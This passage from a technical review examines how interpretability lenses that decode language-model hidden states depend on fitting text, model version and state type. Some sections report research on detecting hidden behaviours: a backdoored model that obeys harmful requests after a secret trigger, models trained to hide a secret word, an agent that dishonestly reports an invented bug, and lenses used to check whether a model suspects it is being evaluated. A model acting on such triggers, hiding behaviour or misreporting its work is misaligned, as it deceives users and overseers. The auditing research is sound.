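To see how often this would happen, He and colleagues identified the most frequent script among the top tokens across layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Prompts whose expected answer was a digit or a name written the same way in both languages showed no such split. The split became less common when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, though the lenses' top tokens disagreed as often as before. Small samples may therefore exaggerate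 how much the fitting text affects the apparent language.

These results come from two medium-sized models and one position per prompt. They show that the top token depends on the fitting text, but they don't establish which lens more accurately reflects what the model is doing.

### Two words, one feature

"London" and 伦敦 mean the same thing, but a comparison of top tokens counts them as completely different. He and colleagues therefore looked for what the two scores have in common.

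They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each row as a weighted sum of a few of them:

u_v = μ + z_v1 d_1 + z_v2 d_2 + … + r_v

Here u_v is the row for token v, μ is the average row, each d_i is a feature direction, z_vi is its weight in that row, and r_v is the remainder the features do not reproduce. If the lens passes on the state s, feature i contributes z_vi × (s · d_i) to the token's score. The score is exactly the sum of these contributions and the terms for μ and r_v.

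For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference, leaving a remainder of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects. The row for "bug" is the same in every context, so the token's score alone is not enough to tell which sense of the word was involved.

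This method can also explain how a small change in a lens can replace one top token with another. Suppose the rows for "London" and 伦敦 share a feature for the city, and each also has a feature for its own language. With the English lens, the city feature adds 4 to both scores, the English feature adds 1 to "London", and the Chinese feature adds 0.5 to 伦敦, so "London" scores higher, 5 to 4.5. With the Chinese lens, the English feature adds 0.5 and the Chinese feature adds 1, so 伦敦 scores higher by the same margin. The city feature still contributes at least 80% of each score.

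These numbers are invented, but the real London example follows the same pattern: one feature, which He and colleagues call the dominant feature, contributes the most to both top tokens. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same dominant feature on 75%.

Among the cases in which the top tokens differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44% on Qwen and 60 to 61% on Ministral. For those cases on Qwen, the full lists of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The similarity was still 0.44 without the dominant features, so the overlap does not come from a single feature.

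Across all prompts and layers, English and Chinese lenses averaged a similarity of about 0.70 on both models. Different concepts from the same family of tasks scored below 0.10. This is better evidence of shared meaning than a match between dominant features, because some features only represent things like capital letters or a leading space. But Ministral lenses fitted in the same language scored 0.98 to 0.99, so a change of language alters more than the final choice between two translations.

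In 56% of the cases on Qwen where the top tokens differed, the dominant features differed too, so much of the disagreement isn't a matter of translation. People most need a fitted lens at earlier layers, but the overlap was weakest at the earliest layer tested, where the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses shared a dominant feature on only 26% of prompts.

The feature dictionary does not depend on the text used to fit the lenses, so it is suitable for comparing them. However, its training gave extra weight to tokens that the model often predicts on English text, so it may describe English rows more accurately than Chinese ones. The features also vary between training runs. In a set of word comparisons on Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained dictionary recovered 72 to 75% of the related tokens on which two earlier dictionaries agreed.

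### Why a small corpus can be enough

This seems to conflict with the reported robustness of the Jacobian lens. Ten fitting texts were enough for it to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found only modest gains from using up to 1,000. They also found no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first few positions of each text, or positions followed by something other than a letter or digit. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes from these results that ten texts work almost as well as 1,000 and that even one is "pretty respectable".

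The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different sources of error. A matrix estimated from n texts can be written as

J_n = J_C + E_n

where J_C is the matrix that unlimited text of the same kind would give, and E_n is sampling noise. Adding texts reduces E_n. It does nothing to J_C, which changes only when the kind of text changes.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a blog post about the engineering resources the method requires, measured the noise on GPT-2 medium with text from Wikipedia. The error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many texts to reach the same accuracy. A corpus large enough for late layers may therefore be too small for early ones.

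The post estimated the noise by fitting matrices on two separate sets of texts, A and B, and subtracting one from the other:

J_A − J_B = (J_C + E_A) − (J_C + E_B) = E_A − E_B

J_C cancels, so two samples of English text can give almost identical lenses even if Chinese text would give a very different one. This is the pattern He and colleagues found on Ministral.

*DANGERLENS* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to look for dangerous content that safety training may hide, ran a check of this kind. It refitted the lenses for two versions of a model on three separate slices of generic text, each with 333 samples. The main difference between the versions changed by no more than 0.004. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on which generic texts were chosen, but the check didn't cover other kinds of text, such as legal documents or transcripts of AI agents at work.

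The studies also measured success differently. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often a known concept came near the top at any layer, while He and colleagues counted every change in the top token at a particular layer. In the invented London example, both lenses rank "London" in the top two, but their top tokens differ. If "London" is the concept being sought, both lenses score the same on pass@2.

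Fitting on a second corpus may be more useful than fitting on a larger one. He and colleagues took about 11 hours on one A40 graphics card to fit a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts, and they estimate about 110 hours for the usual 1,000. Ten lenses could be fitted in the same time on 100 texts each, with a different language or subject for each lens. Words that appear in the readings from all ten are less likely to come from the fitting text.

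He et al. changed only the language of their corpora, but they suggest a test that changes the subject matter instead. Researchers sometimes use lenses to check whether a model suspects that it is being evaluated. One could fit several lenses on texts in the same language that differ in how often they discuss oversight, then apply the lenses to the same hidden states. If the apparent signs of suspicion change, an auditor might mistake a feature of the fitting text for a fact about the model.

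### Do multilingual models think in English?

The choice of fitting text casts the most doubt on an existing claim about which language a model uses in its intermediate computation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Chinese request for the opposite of "small", Gurnee and colleagues found the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, next to the Chinese answer, 大. They suggested that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and translates the result.

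The English words alone are weak evidence for this, because a lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown mainly Chinese words for the same states. The lens for Sonnet was fitted on text that resembled pretraining data. If most of that text was English, the averaged matrix would favour the words that a concept leads to in English.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a causal test. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the model used something along those directions, whatever text the lens was fitted on. But the swap would also work if "big" and 大 share a feature for the concept of size, as many translations seem to do in He and colleagues' analysis. Changing that feature would change the answer in any language. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a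 shared concept, but weaker evidence that the concept is specifically English.

Nanda and his co-workers included the multilingual test when they replicated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used the Chinese word for each intermediate concept as one of the baselines and report that the original finding held for both readings and swaps. However, they fitted their main lens on text from the Pile, which is mostly English. Its directions for Chinese words therefore describe how concepts lead to those words in mostly English text, which may have put Chinese at a disadvantage in the comparison.

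The fitting text alone does not determine which language appears. On ambiguous English text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry, the same researchers found Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", such as 什么意思. Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to notice a pun or continue a rhyme, though Nanda calls these results preliminary. The tokens may be Chinese partly because a lens can only return single tokens, and Qwen has single tokens for these Chinese phrases, while the English equivalents take several words.

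#### Evidence from the logit lens

The best-known evidence for English in the middle layers comes from the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", with no translation. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese 花 overtook it only near the end.

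English also appeared when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, though in that task the Chinese word rose at the same time. The pattern held in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would learn to map an English-like state to the Chinese answer, hiding the effect they were looking for.

An unembedding that favours English tokens could also explain the result, as Northeastern's course notes suggest. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text. Nanda describes one way such a bias could arise. A token's score is the length of its unembedding row times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them. If the row for "flower" were 20% longer than the row for 花, and a state pointed equally towards both, the score for "flower" would be 20% higher. This bias could explain why the English word scores higher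 than the Chinese one, but not why the English word has the right meaning.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens's readings. The equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B those of prepositions and articles rarely did. A bias pulling every state towards English should have affected these grammatical words too, although they are harder to match between languages.

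For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which Schut and colleagues list as trained only on English, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference when models translated from English into Chinese. Llama 3.1-8B decoded mostly to English until the final layers. Aya-23-8B decoded to several languages. English was still the strongest, but Japanese also appeared, though it was neither the source nor the target language. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Chinese, decoded to Chinese through most of its layers.

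Some of the Chinese in that last model's intermediate layers may be an early prediction of the output, because the answer was in Chinese. But Wendler and colleagues found that English appeared first when the original Llama 2 translated into Chinese, so the extra training probably made a difference. The adapted model has different layers and, with about 20,000 extra tokens in its vocabulary, a different unembedding. The logit lens can't separate the effects of these two differences.

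#### Evidence without a lens

Schut and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem because it doesn't decode hidden states. They computed steering vectors for topics from sentences in different languages and added them to the hidden states while the model wrote. A trial succeeded if the new sentence contained the intended word and remained coherent. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best. When the model was writing in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, they did better than vectors computed from sentences in that language.

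If the models represented topics the same way in every language, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the models understand English best, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, but part of each vector was specific to its language.

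A limited version of the claim doesn't depend on a fitted lens. In models trained mostly on English, the middle layers seem to represent the meaning of nouns and verbs in a form closer to English than to other languages. This doesn't require the model to translate a Chinese prompt into English and then reason in English words. Wendler and colleagues themselves rejected that explanation and proposed instead that the model uses an abstract space of concepts biased towards English.

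## What happens when a lens fitted on one model reads another?

Many open models exist in several versions. Developers train a base model on a large amount of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations or solved problems. Fitting a Jacobian lens can take many hours, so some researchers fit it once, on the base model, and use it on the later versions too. The model they fit the lens on is called the source model, and the model they use it to read is called the target model.

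If the two models don't match, the only sign may be that the borrowed lens's words are wrong.

### Three changes between the models

Fine-tuning can change a reading in three ways. The fine-tuned model may produce different hidden states on the same text. Its later layers may process a given state differently. The final steps that turn a state into tokens may also differ, because training changed the normalisation or the unembedding, or because the tokenizer assigns the unembedding's rows to different tokens.

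Let h be a hidden state of the target, J_S and J_T the Jacobian matrices of source and target for that layer, and U_S and U_T their unembeddings. Ignoring normalisation, a lens fitted on the target gives the logits U_T J_T h, and the borrowed lens gives U_S J_S h. Adding and subtracting U_S J_T h splits the difference into two terms:

U_T J_T h − U_S J_S h = U_S (J_T − J_S) h + (U_T − U_S) J_T h

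The first term is the error from the later layers, and the second is the error from the output head. The change in the states doesn't appear, because both lenses read the same h.

It does appear when someone compares the two models on the same text. If their states are h_S and h_T, the difference between their own readings is

U_T J_T h_T − U_S J_S h_S = U_S J_S (h_T − h_S) + U_S (J_T − J_S) h_T + (U_T − U_S) J_T h_T

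Applying the source's lens to both models leaves only the first term, so any difference between the readings comes from the states alone. But the readings describe how the source would use those states, and the target may use them differently.

The depth of the layer affects the terms differently. The effect of a state on the final state at its own position is a product with one factor for each later layer:

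(I + G_L) … (I + G_(ℓ+2)) (I + G_(ℓ+1))

Here G_i is the derivative of layer i's update. If fine-tuning changes every G_i slightly, the change in the product is approximately a sum with one term per later layer. The mismatch between J_T and J_S therefore tends to be largest in early layers and disappears at the last one. The states tend to change more in later layers, since a state at layer 30 has passed through 30 retrained layers and a state at layer 2 through only two. The output head can cause errors at any depth.

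The changes aren't fully independent, because J_T is an average over the target's own states, and the derivative of a nonlinear layer depends on the state it receives. Fine-tuning that alters only the first few layers can therefore change J_T in later ones.

Normalisation complicates the equations only a little. If it just rescales the state, its learned scales can be multiplied into the columns of U. A different tokenizer is a bigger problem, because the subtraction U_T − U_S makes sense only if each row stands for the same token in both models. A token that only the target has also cannot appear in a reading made with the source's head.

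### Borrowed lenses in the toy model

In the toy model, the later layers rotate the middle state (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the model outputs "red". A Jacobian lens fitted on this model contains the same rotation. If we use that lens on a target model whose later layers leave (0, 2) unchanged, it gives "red" a probability of 86.7%, while the target itself gives that probability to "Mars".

The first error term accounts for all of this:

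J_T − J_S = [ 1 −1 ; 1 1 ]

Multiplying this by (0, 2) gives (−2, 2), so the correct logits are 2 lower for "red" and 2 higher for "Mars" than with the borrowed lens, and the logit for "The" is unchanged.

Combining the source's matrix with the target's own output head can make the reading worse. Suppose a second target's later layers also leave the state unchanged, but its unembedding rows have rotated to (0, 1) for "red", (−1, 0) for "Mars" and (1, −1) for "the". Then U_T J_T equals U_S J_S, so this target gives the same answers as the source for every middle state, and the borrowed lens is exactly right. If we replace only the head, the lens applies the rotation twice, once through the source's matrix and again through the target's unembedding rows.

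| Target model | Target's output | Source's matrix and head | Source's matrix, target's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | red | red | red |
| Later layers leave the state unchanged | Mars | red | red |
| Later layers leave the state unchanged, and the unembedding has rotated | red | red | the |

Every word in the table has a probability of 86.7%, so the lens's confidence doesn't help to identify the wrong readings.

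### Final-layer states

At the last layer a lens needs no fitted matrix, and the correct reading of the target's final state is its actual output:

output = softmax(U_T norm_T(h_final))

If the decoded final state differs from the target's output by more than rounding error, the setup has a mistake. At least four mistakes can cause this difference.

One mistake is to apply an earlier layer's matrix. In the original toy model, the final state (2, 0) correctly reads as "red", but an earlier layer's matrix rotates it again to (0, −2), which reads as "the". This can happen if one list of layers starts with the original token vectors and another starts with the first layer's output, so that every matrix is off by one layer. The resulting words may still look sensible, since tuned-lens translators usually work almost as well on neighbouring layers.

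Another is to use the source's head. The error is then (U_T − U_S) h_final, and the reading is the prediction the source would make if it had reached the target's final state. This may be useful for comparing the two models, but it isn't the target's output. In a chart that uses the base model's head for every layer, the last row won't match the fine-tuned model's output.

A lens may also target the penultimate layer, as the default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Such a lens has no matrix for the final state, and its matrix for the penultimate state is the identity. Decoding the penultimate state leaves out the last layer's update, so the result shouldn't match the model's output. Checking the head still requires decoding the real final state.

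The fourth mistake is to normalise twice. Suppose a program returns a list of hidden states whose last entry has already gone through final normalisation. Code that treats all entries alike will normalise that one again. Repeating the division by the state's size is harmless, but applying the learned scales again can change which word scores highest. If the scales are 2 and 3 and the state is (4, 2), one normalisation gives a vector proportional to (8, 6), and "red" scores higher than "Mars". A second gives one proportional to (16, 18), and "Mars" scores higher. If all the scales are equal, the second pass changes nothing, so the mistake can go unnoticed in a simple test. The remedy is to apply only the unembedding to the last entry and still normalise the earlier ones.

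### Tuned lenses on other layers and on a chat model

Belrose and colleagues tested translators trained on one layer of Pythia 12B on other layers, and found that the results depended on the direction of the transfer. Translators trained on layers with two very large outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than the other way round, possibly because they relied on the outliers. Transfer between models might depend on direction for the same reason, so even if a base model's lens works on a fine-tuned version, the fine-tuned version's lens may not work on the base model.

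They also tested whether a lens fitted on LLaMA 13B works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The transferred lens combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own unembedding. For comparison, they trained a second lens directly on Vicuna, using the same collection of general text, RedPajama.

On RedPajama, the borrowed lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of Vicuna's own lens. On a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The borrowed lens was much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations that the tuned lens uses, which reduces the need to train a new lens for each fine-tuned model.

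The worst case is larger than it looks because most tokens cover several bytes, so the loss per token is higher than the loss per byte. Surprisingly, the gap appeared on general text, even though Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations. One possible reason is that Vicuna's own lens was trained on RedPajama with Vicuna's states, which gave it an advantage. Neither lens was trained on the conversations, so that advantage may have disappeared there.

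This test measures how well the lens predicts Vicuna's output on average. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens relied almost entirely on its bias vector. If that is also true of LLaMA, the early translators could transfer well just because the two models use common words about equally often. An average over many positions can also hide a failure at a few important ones.

### Which output head belongs with a borrowed matrix?

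*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports such a failure. The study follows an open model, Olmo-3-7B, through three stages of fine-tuning. SFT trains the model on example answers, DPO then trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and the last stage rewards it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. The developers published a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each stage.

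The Jacobian lens was fitted on the base model, using 616 sequences of general text, each 128 tokens long. Dalton used its matrices on all the checkpoints without refitting. The checkpoints share an architecture and vocabulary, so each row of the unembedding stands for the same token in every checkpoint.

The test texts were worked additions with steps such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". In 30 of these steps, Dalton read the hidden state just before the carried digit and again just before the result. Each reading used the same matrix, fitted on the base model, followed by either the checkpoint's own normalisation and head or the base model's. The table gives the median rank, at layer 23, of the number that came next in the text.

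| Position | Checkpoint | Rank with its own head | Rank with the base model's head | Steps where the base model's head ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit | SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 26 of 30 |
| Before the carried digit | DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Before the carried digit | Final | 49,591 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Before the result | SFT | 1 | 1 | 2 of 30 |
| Before the result | DPO | 1.5 | 1 | 14 of 30 |
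| Before the result | Final | 2 | 1 | 15 of 30 |

The reading before the carried digit was either excellent or useless, depending on which head was used. The choice of head made little difference before the result, because the heads tied on most of the steps at the SFT checkpoint and on about half of those at the other two.

The first result is surprising because using the target's own head removes the head's error and leaves only U_T (J_T − J_S) h. The toy model's second target fails in the same way. If training changes the later layers and the head together, the two changes can cancel in the target, and replacing only one of them stops them from cancelling. If this also explains the Olmo result, which is a guess, the change would have to affect some directions much more than others, because the checkpoints' own heads worked well before the result. Decoding each checkpoint's final states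 with its own head would rule out a mistake in the code.

The result also seems to conflict with Belrose and colleagues' finding that translators fitted on another model worked well on Vicuna when used with Vicuna's own output head. The two tests differ in the kind of lens, the amount of fine-tuning and the measure. Dalton also chose the 30 steps because blocking the model's attention to them strongly affected what it wrote next. These steps are therefore unusual, and the average mismatch across ordinary text may be much smaller.

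If the digit ranks well with the base model's head, the base model's final steps can recover it from the transported state. This doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the state in that way. Dalton prefers the base model's head for comparing checkpoints because it matches the fitted matrix and stays the same across checkpoints, but treats the readings as approximate.

The next token is also an imperfect standard for judging a reading here. In the step "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the top five tokens from the final checkpoint's state before the carried digit were all variants of "carry", while "1" ranked 82nd. "Carry" describes the calculation well but is scored as a miss. Before the result, "9" ranked first with a probability of 84.8%.

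In another step, "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens ranked 14, the subtotal without the carry, above 15 at every checkpoint. With the base model's states, 14 had a probability of 36.8% and 15 had 7.5%. With the final checkpoint's states, the probabilities were 3.0% and 1.2%. The matrix and head were the same each time, so the drop must come from the states. But the final checkpoint may use the subtotal just as much, if its later layers have learned to respond to a weaker signal.

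Dalton also measured how far the states moved between checkpoints. Of the three layers tested (7, 15 and 23), layer 23 changed most. The largest changes came just before the carried digit, where the choice of head also mattered most. The states changed much more from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final checkpoint. The lens readings changed in a similar pattern, but this isn't independent evidence, because with a fixed matrix and head the readings could change only when the states did.

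### Decoding what fine-tuning changed

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the base model's lenses to search for hidden behaviours. They decoded the difference between the fine-tuned model's states and the base model's, rather than the fine-tuned model's states themselves.

Their best method works on the weights. In every layer, attention and the MLP each end with a matrix that writes into the residual stream. They subtract the base model's version of that matrix from the fine-tuned one:

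ΔW = W_T − W_S

A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the changed matrix can add the most to the residual stream. The method keeps four directions per matrix, or eight per layer, and decodes each one with the base model's lens and head. It decodes both u and −u for each direction u because the decomposition doesn't determine the sign. It needs no example of the hidden behaviour and doesn't require running the fine-tuned model.

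With the J++-lens, this method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The lens had been fitted on the base model, using only 64 Wikipedia passages. This is good evidence that a base model's lens can find useful words in a fine-tuned version. It doesn't show whether a refitted lens would do better, because every reading in the comparison used the base model's lens. The score also required a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

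Petrowitsch and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the base model's head. Keeping it ensures that the head can't cause differences between their methods or introduce new signals of its own. An auditor in this setting always has the base model, and needs to fit the lens only once for all of its fine-tuned versions.

The drawback is that a vector J_S u describes how the base model's later layers, not the fine-tuned model's, would treat the added direction. Suppose fine-tuning changes layer 10 so that it writes an arbitrary signal, and layer 20 so that it turns that signal into text about whales. The base model's lens at layer 10 can't connect the signal with "whale", because the base model never learned the link. Decoding the weight changes at every layer reduces this problem, since the change at layer 20 may still point towards "whale".

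A word in the difference may also come from fine-tuning in general. To check, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. The controls ruled out one apparent sign of hidden behaviour, the refusal words in the difference for a model that obeyed harmful requests after a secret trigger.

### Did Anthropic refit the lens after training?

The question affects one of the main findings in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares a production model with the base model it was trained from. In one example, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the production model was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that post-training,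 which turns a base model into an assistant, leads the model to represent the assistant's reactions earlier.

Gurnee and colleagues write that they applied the lens "identically to both" models. They may have used one set of matrices for both, or fitted a separate set for each by the same method. If they used one set, the difference in the readings comes only from the states, though the lens may suit one model better than the other. If they fitted separate sets, the difference could also come from the later layers or the head.

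Some of their comparisons are informative under either reading. When the user reported a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the production model's top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The model and lens were the same in both cases, so the contrast with "unsafe" must come from the states. In another test, users mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they ranked high mainly in the production model. The lens can therefore show these words in the base model, though it could still be less sensitive to them during the user's message.

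A later experiment tests the lens's directions in a fine-tuned model more directly. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it without interruption on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

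After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in these contexts. Removing the directions for 176 words of this kind raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. The directions clearly affected the trained model's behaviour, regardless of how the researchers had fitted the lens. On a second benchmark, removing a similar set of directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

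### Light and heavy retraining

The evidence on transfer is more systematic for another method of putting hidden states into words, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models trained together. One writes a description of a hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. The better the rebuilt state matches the original, the more information the description preserves.

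Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders trained on four models to fine-tuned versions of the same models. Their main measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction. They also define an activation shift, which measures how far fine-tuning moves a state:

activation shift = squared distance between the two models' states / typical variance of the original model's states

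Both models read the same prompt, and all states are first scaled to the same length. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the state unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the state about as much as neutral prompts typically differ from one another.

The test used 20 versions of each original model, trained to hide a secret word in the game Taboo. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE on neutral prompts and prompts about the game.

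| Original model | Shift, neutral | Shift, Taboo | FVE change, neutral | FVE change, Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Transfer worked well on the first three models. It was clearly worse on Llama, especially on prompts about the game. But Llama's autoencoder started from a higher FVE, so even its worst results were comparable to those on the original Qwen model.

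The original Qwen autoencoder became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then given new instruction training. Its performance did not change significantly on a version of Qwen that had received only brief training to make its tone more human. Sharing a base model therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder will transfer.

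The size of the shift doesn't fully predict the loss either. Gemma-3-27B's states shifted by 0.516 on the Taboo prompts with little effect on reconstruction, while Qwen's shifted by 0.300 and reconstruction improved. Llama's states shifted more than the other models' did, and its autoencoder also lost more FVE per unit of shift.

Fine-tuning moved the model's intermediate states roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the trained behaviour as on neutral ones. A lens fitted on another model that works on general text may therefore fail on the prompts that matter to someone studying the fine-tuned model.

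Autoencoders are only partly comparable to lenses, because an autoencoder's score depends on the states at one layer and not on what the model does with them afterwards. High FVE on a fine-tuned model suggests that its states still resemble those the autoencoder was trained on, but J_T could differ from J_S even if the states had hardly changed.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the autoencoders to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original's. For most of the Taboo models, some of these descriptions named the secret word. To check whether the autoencoders produced the same words for every model, they counted how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' secret words. "Book" appeared frequently for all of them, so finding it in the descriptions of the model whose secret word was "book" was weak evidence that the autoencoders had detected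 the secret.

### Unrelated models need an alignment map

Fine-tuning starts from the source's weights, so the target inherits the source's coordinates. If two models are trained separately, the first number in one model's hidden state has nothing to do with the first number in the other's, even if both models represent the same concepts. The states may also have different lengths, and then the source's matrix can't multiply the target's states.

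A borrowed lens then needs an alignment map M, a matrix that converts the target's states into the source's coordinates:

borrowed reading = softmax(U_S norm_S(J_S M h_T))

To see why the map is necessary, suppose a toy target stores its two numbers in the opposite order, so that (2, 0) at its middle layer means what (0, 2) means in the source. Without M, the source's lens rotates (2, 0) to (0, −2) and gives "the". If M swaps the two numbers first, the lens receives (0, 2) and gives "red", as it does for the source's own (0, 2).

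For real models, we have to estimate M from paired states, which we get by running both models on the same text. Ridge regression, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses for maps between models, can estimate M with the target's states as inputs and the source's as outputs. If the models split text into different tokens, we also have to decide which positions correspond, for example by using only the last token of each word. Since the models may have different depths, we also have to choose which source layer matches the layer being read.

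Research on model stitching gives some reason to expect such maps to work. Stitching connects the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another, and an affine map was enough to join independently trained networks with little loss of performance. Belrose and colleagues cite this research and regard the tuned lens as a similar connection within a single model, from a middle layer straight to the unembedding.

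Stitching shows only that the combined network can do its task, not that the map translates every concept faithfully. Like a tuned lens, a fitted map can rely on any association in the text used to fit it. It also can't convey a distinction that is missing from the source model. If the target model represents two kinds of software bug differently but the source represents them the same way, the output words will be the same for both bugs.

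The reading therefore depends on the target's state, the map, and the source's later layers and head, and an error in any of them can change the words. If the target's weights are available, fitting a new lens on the target is usually simpler.

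## Can a lens fitted on text read states that do not come from text?

Researchers usually fit a lens on the hidden states a model computes while reading ordinary text. Some models also compute states in other ways. A latent-reasoning model works through a problem in vectors before it writes an answer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times over each token. A vision-language model converts an image into hidden states and processes them alongside a question's text. If a lens shows nothing useful on such states, the states may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for, or the lens may be unable to read it.

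### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model that reasons in text picks a token at each step, and that token's vector becomes the next input. Latent-reasoning models skip the choice of token and feed the final-layer state back in:

- Text: next input = vector of the chosen token
- Coconut: next input = h_final
- CODI: next input = MLP(h_final), where the MLP is a small trained network

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies both designs in versions built on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model takes six latent steps and then writes its answer in ordinary text.

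Decoding a final-layer state normally gives the model's output. At a latent step, the same calculation gives the word the model would have ranked highest if it had been generating text. The model never uses that word, so there is no output to check the reading against.

The readings are often sensible anyway. One problem was to find the total time Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the subtotals 30 and 40 and the answer 70 each ranked first at a different position, in that order.

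To test this on a whole dataset, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the top ten tokens at each latent step and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution. They found one for up to 65 to 93% of the arithmetic problems the model answered correctly, depending on the model. They found one less often when the model's answer was wrong.

Ten tokens at each of six steps give up to 60 candidates, so some small numbers could match by chance. A second method guards against this by proposing calculations that a latent state might hold, then changing the prompt and checking whether the readings change to match. It verified a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

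A number's absence from the top tokens is weaker evidence on some models than on others. In three of the four combinations of design and base model, the top ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. In the fourth, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, it took 5,000 tokens to reach 90%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded only the arithmetic problems, because the models did not need their latent steps to answer two sets of logic puzzles. When the researchers skipped the latent reasoning, the answers almost always stayed the same. Any words a lens found in those steps would therefore be weak evidence of how the model solved the puzzle.

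*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* reports a more direct test on the Llama version of CODI. With the logit lens, intermediate results appeared mainly in the third and fifth of the six latent vectors. The researchers then replaced latent vectors with vectors from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problem had the same intermediate result, and the answer changed as expected when it had a different one. These swaps support the lens readings without relying on the unembedding. But the model is small and solves only maths problems, and the researchers think more advanced latent-reasoning models may be much harder to interpret.

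*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also combined the logit lens with probes and patching on CODI. It averaged the lens's probability for the correct intermediate value over all layers, including the early ones, where the logit lens is least reliable. A low average could therefore be due to the lens's unreliability, so the probe and patching results are important.

### Should the lens train on latent states?

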